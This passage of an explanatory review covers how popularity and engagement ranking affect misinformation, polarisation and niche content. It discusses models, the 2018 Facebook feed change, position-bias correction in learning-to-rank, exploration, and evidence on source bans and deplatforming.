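Extreme news gained in this experiment because its readers were more active and had their own lists, not because there were few extreme articles. Centrists clicked on centrist news about twice as often as chance would predict, a stronger preference for their own side than any other group showed. This casts some doubt on the idea that people in the political middle are indifferent.

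### A model in which engagement rewards the extremes

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, model the effects of a higher η. People in the model look for the truth about some question, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person has an opinion and each news item has a position, both normally distributed around the truth. Before clicking, people can see only which side an item is on. As in the 2019 model, they choose a side first.

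After clicking, only "active" people like or share, and only if the item is within half a standard deviation of their own opinion. In the simplest version, the chance that someone with opinion $x$ is active is

$$p_A(x) = 1 - e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-\theta}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

where θ is the truth and σ is the standard deviation of people's opinions. This is 0 for someone exactly in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation from it and 86% at two.

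They prove that raising η then raises engagement (the number of clicks, likes and shares), misinformation (how far the clicked items are from the truth on average) and polarisation (how far apart the two sides are in what they read). In a simulated example, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. Personalisation raises engagement and polarisation but has almost no effect on misinformation. The proofs assume that an item's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity, an assumption that fits their simulations well.

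The result depends on extreme people being much more active than moderate ones. If everybody is equally active, a higher η lowers misinformation to 1.7 and polarisation to 1.3 in the same example, because most people are near the truth and like items near it. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio think the equal-activity case describes entertainment and sport. They cite a study of 10 million Facebook users in which sharing was concentrated at the political extremes for hard news but not for soft news.

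The rates that D'Ignazi and colleagues measured lie between these two cases. In a normal distribution, 38% of people are within half a standard deviation of the middle, and 14% are between one and two standard deviations out on a given side. If 35% of the first group and 50% of the second were active, items in the middle would still get about twice as many likes, and raising η would bring people closer to the truth. But the experiment's participants clustered towards the ends, which shifts likes towards extreme items. Whether rewarding likes spreads extreme news therefore depends on how many people hold extreme views as well as on how active they are.

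The model also places the truth in the middle, so "misinformation" means roughly the same as extremism. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio acknowledge that the results may change if the truth is far from the line between the two sides.

### Facebook's change in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook began to give more weight to comments, reactions and shares when ordering its News Feed, with the stated aim of promoting "meaningful social interactions". Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio treat this as a rise in η and look for its effects in surveys from two countries.

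In Italy they used polls by Ipsos from June 2017 to June 2018, with 26,558 respondents. They compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't, before and after the change. The share who placed themselves on the left or right, or at either extreme, instead of in the centre, centre-left or centre-right, rose by 4.6 percentage points more among the internet users, from an average of 36% before the change. Internet users also became more hostile to parties they opposed relative to those they liked, by 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57. (The paper describes this as about 0.9 of a standard deviation, but these figures give 0.12.)

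The US analysis compared Facebook users with people who used other social media, using six Pew Research Center surveys from 2016 to 2019 with 11,234 respondents. The share who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 7.2 percentage points more among Facebook users, from an average of 19% (95% confidence interval about 0.6 to 14 points).

This evidence is suggestive at best. The Italian polls had no question about Facebook use, so the study used general internet use as a proxy. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the rise in extremism first became significant around then, in the third month after the change. Excluding January to March made the estimates larger, but an election can affect people's politics long after the vote. Facebook's change also made the feed more personal by giving less weight to interactions between people who weren't friends.

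In randomised experiments on Facebook before the 2020 American election, researchers gave some users a chronological feed and removed reshared posts for others. Users spent less time on the platform and saw more from moderate sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change, contrary to what the surveys suggest. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio reply that three months may be too short and that changing the feed for a few users misses what happens when it changes for everyone. They could be right, but the experiments assigned feeds at random, unlike the surveys. The evidence that ranking changes what people read is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes what they believe.

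### A tax on engagement

In the model, the platform wants a high η because it profits from engagement, but a lower η would leave people better informed. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio propose that the platform pay a tax τ on each like or share. Regulators would not need to judge which posts are false, and they suggest the tax could apply only to subjects such as politics or health.

They expect the platform to choose a lower η as the tax rises. In the model as they set it up, however, the tax works more like a switch. Each of the $N$ users clicks exactly one item, so the number of clicks is fixed. If $H$ is the number of likes and shares, the platform's profit is

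$$\Pi = N + H - \tau H = N + (1-\tau)H$$

If τ is below 1, the platform gains from every like and wants η as high as possible. If τ is above 1, it loses money on every like and sets η to zero. The platform would respond gradually only if the model included another factor, such as a penalty for annoying moderate users. The tax would also do harm where likes come evenly from everybody, because a higher η improves information there. That is a good reason to limit the tax to certain subjects, although someone would then have to decide which posts are political.

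### Few items or few fans

Research on recommender systems often finds that niche items and the people who like them lose out, which seems to contradict the few-get-richer effect. *Stay or Stray*, by Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), models how niche users can lose out. Some users like popular items and others like niche items, and the system must guess which kind of user has arrived. People in that user's group become more likely to return if the guess is correct and less likely if it is wrong. The system learns most from the group that visits most, so its guesses suit that group best. Above a certain share of popular-item users, niche users visit less and less, the system learns even less about them, and eventually they all leave.

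The threshold depends on how similar the two groups' profiles are. If the profiles are different enough, both groups stay. In the main simulation the profiles were similar and the threshold was 35%, so the "niche" group disappeared even when it made up half of all users.

The researchers also analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Nearly half of the users who mostly played niche music stopped using the platform for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Users who left also tended to click items further down their lists. This fits the model, but niche listeners may differ in other ways, for example by using several music services.

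In the few-get-richer effect, a small class has few items, whereas a niche in recommender research has few fans. Niche music has few fans per song but a very large number of songs, so both theories predict that it does badly. The 2019 model can separate the effects of the number of items and the number of fans. The table gives a class's long-run share of clicks in the earlier case, with 20 items, β = 1.1 and seven fans of one class for every fan of the other.

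| | 3 items in the class | 17 items in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Many fans (70% of users) | 83% | 62% |
| Few fans (10% of users) | 38% | 17% |

Having many fans instead of few adds 45 percentage points, while having few items instead of many adds only 21, so having few items does not make up for having few fans.

### Searches with few good results

In Germano and Sobbrio's model, a lone false site can collect a large share of clicks. Rare false claims sometimes do well in real searches too, but often because of a "data void", a term Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined for a search that has few or no good results. A false page can then come first because nothing better matches.

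The Nayak notes mention that Google reportedly returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top link for the question "did the Holocaust occur". The notes don't explain why, but perhaps few reliable pages addressed the question in those words, because historians seldom treat it as open. Google later changed its ranking so that reliable results come first for such searches.

In five experiments that Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024, people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results. This supports the worry about data voids, but it isn't evidence for the few-get-richer effect. The experiments didn't vary how many false pages competed with true ones, and in a data void the false pages may be the majority. Adding reliable pages should help there, whereas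 in Germano and Sobbrio's example adding true sites can leave a lone false site with more traffic.

Clicks are also least useful for unusual searches, because few people have made them before. An expert in the Google case compared 3.7 million distinct search phrases on Google and Bing and found that 93% of them appeared only on Google. A page probably ranks first for a rare phrase because of its words, its links or its site's general quality, so the feedback loop from clicks to rank is likely weak for these searches.

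### AI-written answers

Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the results, and people click less often when one appears. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link within the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. Part of the gap may reflect the kinds of searches that get summaries, since a simple question often needs no click.

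If clicks halve, a click-based ranking has half as much evidence for each search, and that evidence comes from people whom the summary didn't satisfy. They may want different pages from the people who stopped at the summary, so the remaining clicks may be less representative. In the two-item example, fewer clicks also make it easier for a better page to overtake one that got ahead by luck, provided that old clicks expire.

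The court found that search engines produce AI answers without using click data directly. According to the Nayak notes, however, Google's Gemini app can base its answers on a fast search tool that relies on a ranking model called RankEmbed. The model, which Google trained on a sample of one month's search data, works well for common searches but can do poorly on rare ones. So in a data void, a reader could get a single written answer based on poor pages, without the list of links where they might have noticed the lack of good sources.

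## What changes when rankings are corrected or sources removed?

A platform that ranks by clicks can change how it counts them, how it places items that few people have seen, or which sources it lists at all. These changes fix different faults. Giving extra credit to clicks in low places, for example, stops early luck from deciding the order, but in the model of Germano and colleagues it leaves the smaller class with its advantage. (Ordering by estimated quality or audience diversity and taxing engagement, all described earlier, are further options.)

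### Giving more credit to clicks in low places

The propensity of a position in a list is the chance that a user looks at it. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each click as one divided by the propensity of its position.

Suppose 100 people see a list. All of them look at the first result, and 20 click it. Only 10 look at the tenth result, and 6 click it. A plain count puts the first result ahead by 20 to 6. The weighted count treats each click on the tenth result as 10 clicks (1/0.1), so the tenth result leads by 60 to 20. This matches how often people clicked each result when they looked at it.

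Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used this idea to teach a program to rank search results. They score a possible new ranking $S$ by

$$\hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{y \text{ clicked in search } i} \frac{\text{rank}(y \mid S)}{p_{k(y)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of searches, $\text{rank}(y \mid S)$ is the place that $S$ would give to the clicked result $y$, and $p_{k(y)}$ is the propensity of the place where the user clicked it. The program looks for the ranking with the lowest score, so it moves up results that people clicked in places where few people look. Results without clicks don't enter the formula, because the log can't show whether people rejected them or never saw them.

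The correction is right on average but adds noise. In the example, the tenth result could easily have received 4 or 8 clicks instead of 6, which would have changed its weighted count to 40 or 80. In simulations by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, a program trained on uncorrected clicks did better when there was little data. With more data it barely improved, while the program trained on corrected clicks came close to one trained on complete relevance ratings. Capping the weights helped with small samples. Overestimating the propensity for the low places did little harm, but underestimating it could make the results worse than with no correction.

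In a popularity ranking, the correction removes the lock-in described earlier. In the two-item example with β = 1.22, the worse item gets 51.5% of the clicks when it is on top, and the item that is 15% better gets 48.5% from second place. If a click in second place counts as 1.22, the better item collects 59.2 points for every 51.5 that the worse one gets. That is exactly 15% more, so the better item gains on the worse one from either place. If the two items are equally good, neither gains on the other on average, so an early lead no longer tends to grow.

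Correcting for position doesn't remove the few-get-richer effect, because in that model a user's propensity to click an item already depends on the size of its class. With only indifferent users, an item in a class of three has 5.7 times the propensity of an item in a class of seventeen, and the weighted count reproduces that ratio. The correction even helps the smaller class. Without it, a class is sure to reach the top only if the other class is more than β times as large, and otherwise luck sometimes keeps the larger class on top. The correction removes that luck, so any difference in size is enough. In a list of 20 with β = 2, the largest class that is sure to reach the top goes from six items to nine.

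### Measuring how often people look at each place

The weights are accurate only if the propensities are. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel estimated the propensities on a live search engine for scientific articles by swapping the top result with the one at a randomly chosen place among the first 21. As with the rotated Reddit posts, comparing one result's click rates in two places gives the ratio of the two places' propensities. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying all the propensities by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best. The experiment ran for seven days, and the lowest estimated propensity was about 0.12, so a click at that place counted about eight times as much as a click at the top.

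They then trained two programs on 21 days of ordinary clicks, one with the correction and one without, and mixed their results in one list to see which program's results people clicked more. The corrected program won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102. It also beat the engine's existing hand-tuned ranking by 87 to 48. This was a fair test with real users, but the search engine was small and specialised.

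Platforms often prefer not to shuffle results. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) worked out what an ordinary click log must contain to correct for position bias without shuffling. They studied a type of search model, used by companies such as Airbnb and Yandex, that predicts clicks by adding two networks' estimates: one of an item's relevance and one of the effect of its position. If each item only ever appears in one position, the two effects can't be separated using the clicks.

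In the two-item example, suppose the worse item has always been on top, with 51.5% of the clicks. The log is equally consistent with a β of 1.22 and a lower item that is 15% better, a β of 1.06 and two equally good items, or a β of 1.5 and a lower item that is 41% better. Once a popularity ranking settles, its items stop moving, so its log can no longer show whether the order is wrong.

Items only need to move enough to link the places in a chain, with one item having appeared in both first and second place, another in both second and third, and so on. Even if no item changes place, the model can still work approximately if items with similar features appear in different places. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke also found that a good existing ranking doesn't bias the estimates if the model describes users' behaviour correctly, but can magnify the model's errors if it doesn't.

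*LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) tries another way to avoid shuffling results. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to score how relevant each result was for 8,439 searches on Viator, a site that sells tours. If two results have the same score but one appears higher on the page, a difference in their clicks should come from position. This holds only if the site's ranking doesn't reflect anything about a tour's appeal that the language model's score misses. That is doubtful for a site with booking records, since it may use them to place tours with strong sales above others that look equally relevant.

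### Tests on Baidu's search logs

Position correction has done better in simulations than on real logs. The largest public dataset for testing it comes from Baidu and has more than 1.2 billion search sessions, plus expert ratings of the results for about 7,000 searches. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) used part of these data to compare programs trained with several corrections to programs trained on raw clicks. The log showed a clear position bias, and correcting for it reliably improved predictions of what users clicked, but didn't reliably bring the rankings closer to the experts' ratings. The training method and the information about each page mattered more.

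*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from 485,342 Baidu sessions. The table shows how well each method's top ten results agreed with the experts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Matching words only, no clicks | 0.477 |
| Raw clicks | 0.495 |
| Clicks corrected for position | 0.493 |
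| Clicks corrected for position and for the whole list | 0.502 |

The last method addresses a different problem, which is that people stop clicking when they have found what they need. Among sessions with clicks, about two thirds had one click and only 1.2% had more than two, although most of the results were relevant. A result without a click may therefore be good even if the user looked at it, so Yu and colleagues give less weight to sessions whose lists were likely to get a click anyway. The gain over raw clicks is statistically reliable but small, about 1.5%, and comes mainly from rare searches.

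Ma got a larger gain by training a program on how far people read in 1.4 million Baidu sessions. On a related measure, where higher is better, it scored 9.10 for the top ten results, compared with 7.60 for a program trained on clicks with the same sessions and inputs. But a standard word-matching formula scored 9.54, even though Ma's program had word-matching scores among its inputs. Expert raters may reward pages that match the search words more than users do, so this doesn't show that users would prefer the word-matching order.

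These tests are weak evidence against correcting popularity rankings. Baidu didn't order its results by a simple click count, and the programs learned general rules from the features of pages instead of adding up each page's clicks. The tests therefore don't show whether correction prevents lock-in, though they suggest that it mainly improves estimates of what people want to click.

### Multiplying clicks by the size of the class

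Germano and colleagues suggest that a ranking should track how many items each class has and use clicks in a way that doesn't depend on that number. They give no formula, but the simplest one that fits their model multiplies an item's clicks by the number of items in its class.

In the earlier example with 3 left-leaning and 17 right-leaning sources, multiplying an indifferent user's propensities of 16.7% and 2.9% by 3 and by 17 gives 50% in both cases. In general, the chance of clicking an item in class $k$ at rank $r$ is proportional to $\beta^{M-r}/M_k$, so the credit it earns is proportional to

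$$M_k \times \frac{\beta^{M-r}}{M_k} = \beta^{M-r}$$

and the size of its class cancels.

Correcting only for class size leaves the effect of rank in place. Every item then earns β times as much credit as the equally good item below it, so any order can last, including one with all three left-leaning sources at the bottom. The order would depend on luck instead of a predictable bias, and correcting for position as well would remove both.

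Germano and Sobbrio estimated what readers might gain if the few-get-richer effect disappeared. They recalculated how often people reach a true site, giving each minority the traffic of a typical minority (about a quarter of the sites) and each majority the traffic of a typical majority. Popularity ranking then did better than random ranking even when the sites were very accurate. In the earlier example with 21 sites that are each right 90% of the time, readers would almost always reach a true site, compared with 78% of the time under ordinary popularity ranking and 87% under random ranking. The calculation simply removes the effect, so it shows the possible benefit but not how a platform could obtain it. They wrote in 2018 that they knew of no ranking algorithm that made such a correction.

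The main risk is that the formula assumes users choose the class first, and they may not. If they treat every item separately, class size doesn't reduce an item's clicks, and multiplying by class size gives each of the 17 right-leaning sources 5.7 times the credit of each left-leaning one. The right-leaning sources would fill the top 17 places, and if everybody clicked by rank alone, the three left-leaning sources would get less than 2% of the clicks. With a class's pull on an indifferent user proportional to $M_k^{\sigma}$, as earlier, the correct multiplier is $M_k^{1-\sigma}$. A platform would need to know σ to apply this, and the cat-and-dog experiment didn't measure it.

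Small changes in how the platform divides sources into classes can also change the ranking. Suppose it splits the 17 right-leaning sources into 9 moderate and 8 strongly right-leaning ones, while readers still distinguish only left from right. The multipliers fall from 17 to 9 and 8, so each right-leaning source earns about half as much credit, which is more than enough to put the three left-leaning sources back on top at β = 1.22. As Gul and colleagues argued, which options count as duplicates depends on the person choosing among them.

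Publishers could also exploit the correction. If a class has three articles and a publisher adds three copies that nobody clicks, the multiplier doubles from 3 to 6, and so does the credit of the original articles. The platform could defend itself by counting only articles that people click, for example with the effective number that economists use to describe how many real competitors a market has:

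$$N_k = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

where $s_j$ is an article's share of its class's clicks. Three articles with equal shares give 3, and unclicked copies add nothing. But clicks depend on position, so the platform would have to correct them first. Otherwise, at β = 1.22, 17 equally good sources next to each other in the list would count as only about nine.

### Showing little-seen items at random

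A ranking can also set aside some views for items that few people have seen. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (2005), Pandey and colleagues proposed adding some randomness to search results so that people could discover good new pages. In their model and simulations, a modest amount improved the results people got over time, but too much harmed the list more than the added knowledge helped. Engineers call this a trade-off between exploring, which means showing an item to learn about it, and exploiting, which means showing what already looks best.

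The amount of randomness a popularity ranking needs depends on how the platform uses the clicks. Suppose the platform adds all clicks together, and the worse of two items is ahead with β = 1.22. The table shows how many views must present the items in random order before the better item starts to catch up.

| How much better the lower item is | Share of views with a random order |
|---|---|
| 5% | 76% |
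| 10% | 52% |
| 15% | 30% |
| 20% | 8% |

These are large shares for any site that wants to show its best guess most of the time. A site can shuffle fewer views if it ranks only by the clicks from the shuffled ones. In those views, an item that is 15% better than its rival gets 53.5% of the clicks, a lead of about 7 clicks in every 100. After about 800 such clicks, the lead is about twice the typical chance variation. If one view in 20 is shuffled, that takes about 16,000 clicks in all. A busy site can wait that long, but a news story may be out of date first.

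Recommender systems commonly explore by inserting random items from a minority class to learn whether people like them. Germano and colleagues object that adding more of these items might reduce the total number of clicks the class gets, so the system would learn less.

Their own model supports this objection only in part. Suppose all users are indifferent, β = 1.22 and the other class has 12 items. In the limit ranking, a minority of three items gets 78% of the clicks and a minority of eight gets 87%, so adding five items raises the minority's total. The total collapses only if the additions make the minority the larger class. The objection is stronger during the first hundred or so clicks, when a small group of items climbs the ranking faster than a large one, and in Germano and Sobbrio's model, where adding a site to a minority group usually reduces the group's traffic.

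The class total may also be the wrong measure, since the purpose of exploration is to learn about individual items. Three items with 78% of the clicks get 26% each on average, while eight items with 87% get 11% each. Adding items therefore slows learning about each one even where the class gains clicks. The objection also concerns only adding items to a list. The swap experiment on the scientific search engine explored by moving items already on the list, which left the size of every class unchanged.

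### Banning some of the misleading sources

Germano and colleagues warn that banning some sources of misinformation could increase total traffic to misinformation, because the remaining sources form a smaller class, which may rise in the ranking.

In the 2019 model, whether this happens depends on the number of other sources. The table shows the long-run traffic share of all misleading sources combined when every user is indifferent and β = 1.22.

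| Misleading sources left | With 12 other sources | With 8 other sources |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | depends on luck | 13% |
| 10 | depends on luck | 15% |
| 8 | 87% | depends on luck |
| 6 | 84% | 79% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% |
| 1 | 74% | 69% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

If 8 misleading sources compete with 12 others, cutting them to 3 lowers their share from 87% to 78%. The ban helps a little, because the misleading sources already held the top places. If 12 misleading sources compete with 8 others, cutting them to 3 raises their share from 13% to 73%, because the ban turns them from the larger group into the smaller one. In this model, the warning therefore applies to searches where misleading sources outnumber the others, as they may in a data void.

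Most of the increase would take time. Just after the ban, the three remaining sources are still at the bottom of the list, and their share rises only from 13% to 23%. If the list had collected 1,000 clicks before the ban, the best placed of the three would need about 430 more clicks to overtake the lowest of the eight other sources. A platform would therefore have time to notice the change and respond, for example by moving the remaining sources down.

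In Germano and Sobbrio's 2018 model, banning misleading sites can backfire even when they are a small minority. With 18 true sites and the earlier settings, four false sites end up with no clicks, three together get 17% of the clicks, and one gets 38%. Banning one of the four would therefore bring false information back, and only removing the last false site brings a clear gain.

All these figures are extreme because of two assumptions. The table assumes that every reader is willing to click a misleading source half the time. Readers who avoid such sources would limit the damage. The calculations also assume that readers choose the class first. If they clicked by rank alone, 12 misleading sources among 20 equally attractive ones would get 60% of the clicks on average over many reruns, and 3 among 11 would get 27%, so a ban would always reduce their total clicks. In both models, every reader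 clicks exactly one item, so a ban can't make anyone leave without clicking.

### What happened after real bans

On January 8, 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts. Stefan McCabe and colleagues tracked more than 500,000 active Twitter users and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that misinformation from the removed accounts disappeared, and that misinformation also fell among people who had followed those accounts. Many people who had spread misinformation but weren't banned also left Twitter. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the fall the ban had caused, because the attack also changed what people posted.

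*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* studied the same ban using posts about vaccines. The odds of a post coming from the political community that included President Trump's account fell to 14% of what earlier trends predicted. The odds later partly recovered, and the paper cautions against judging the policy by that community alone.

In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six operations in which Facebook removed known members of banned hate organisations. On average, the organisations' audiences saw and produced less hateful content afterwards. Both researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, which had an interest in finding that its policy worked but also had data that outsiders lack.

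These results are the opposite of what the ban warning implies for the platforms themselves. If the remaining sources had gained the removed accounts' audience and then climbed in the rankings, people should have seen at least as much of the same material as before. One reason they didn't may be that the remaining accounts were not interchangeable with the removed ones. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* notes that some accounts that repeatedly spread false claims had hundreds of thousands or millions of followers. When such an account disappears, its followers don't automatically follow a smaller one, whereas a reader looking for that kind of source in ranked search results finds the next one on the list.

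Audiences did move when a whole platform closed. Parler, a social network popular with the American right, went offline in January 2021 after other companies stopped serving it. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* found that these users became more active on other fringe platforms, and that their total activity on such platforms did not fall significantly. This does not show the increase in total activity that the ban warning predicts. The users also moved on purpose, not because a ranking pushed the remaining platforms up.

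Researchers disagree about whether removals work, partly because they measure different things. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* describes the evidence as inconsistent, and notes that some studies find banned users move to less regulated platforms and see more radical material there. A removal can reduce harmful content on one site while the total across all sites stays the same.

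None of these studies counted clicks within a popularity-ranked list before and after a ban, so they don't test the mechanism directly. A search engine that drops some sites from its results could test it by comparing searches where the dropped sites had outnumbered the others with searches where they had been a minority. If the 2019 model is right, clicks on the remaining sites of that kind should rise above the group's previous total only where the dropped sites had been the majority. If the 2018 model is closer to the truth, clicks should also rise above that total where the dropped sites had been a small minority.
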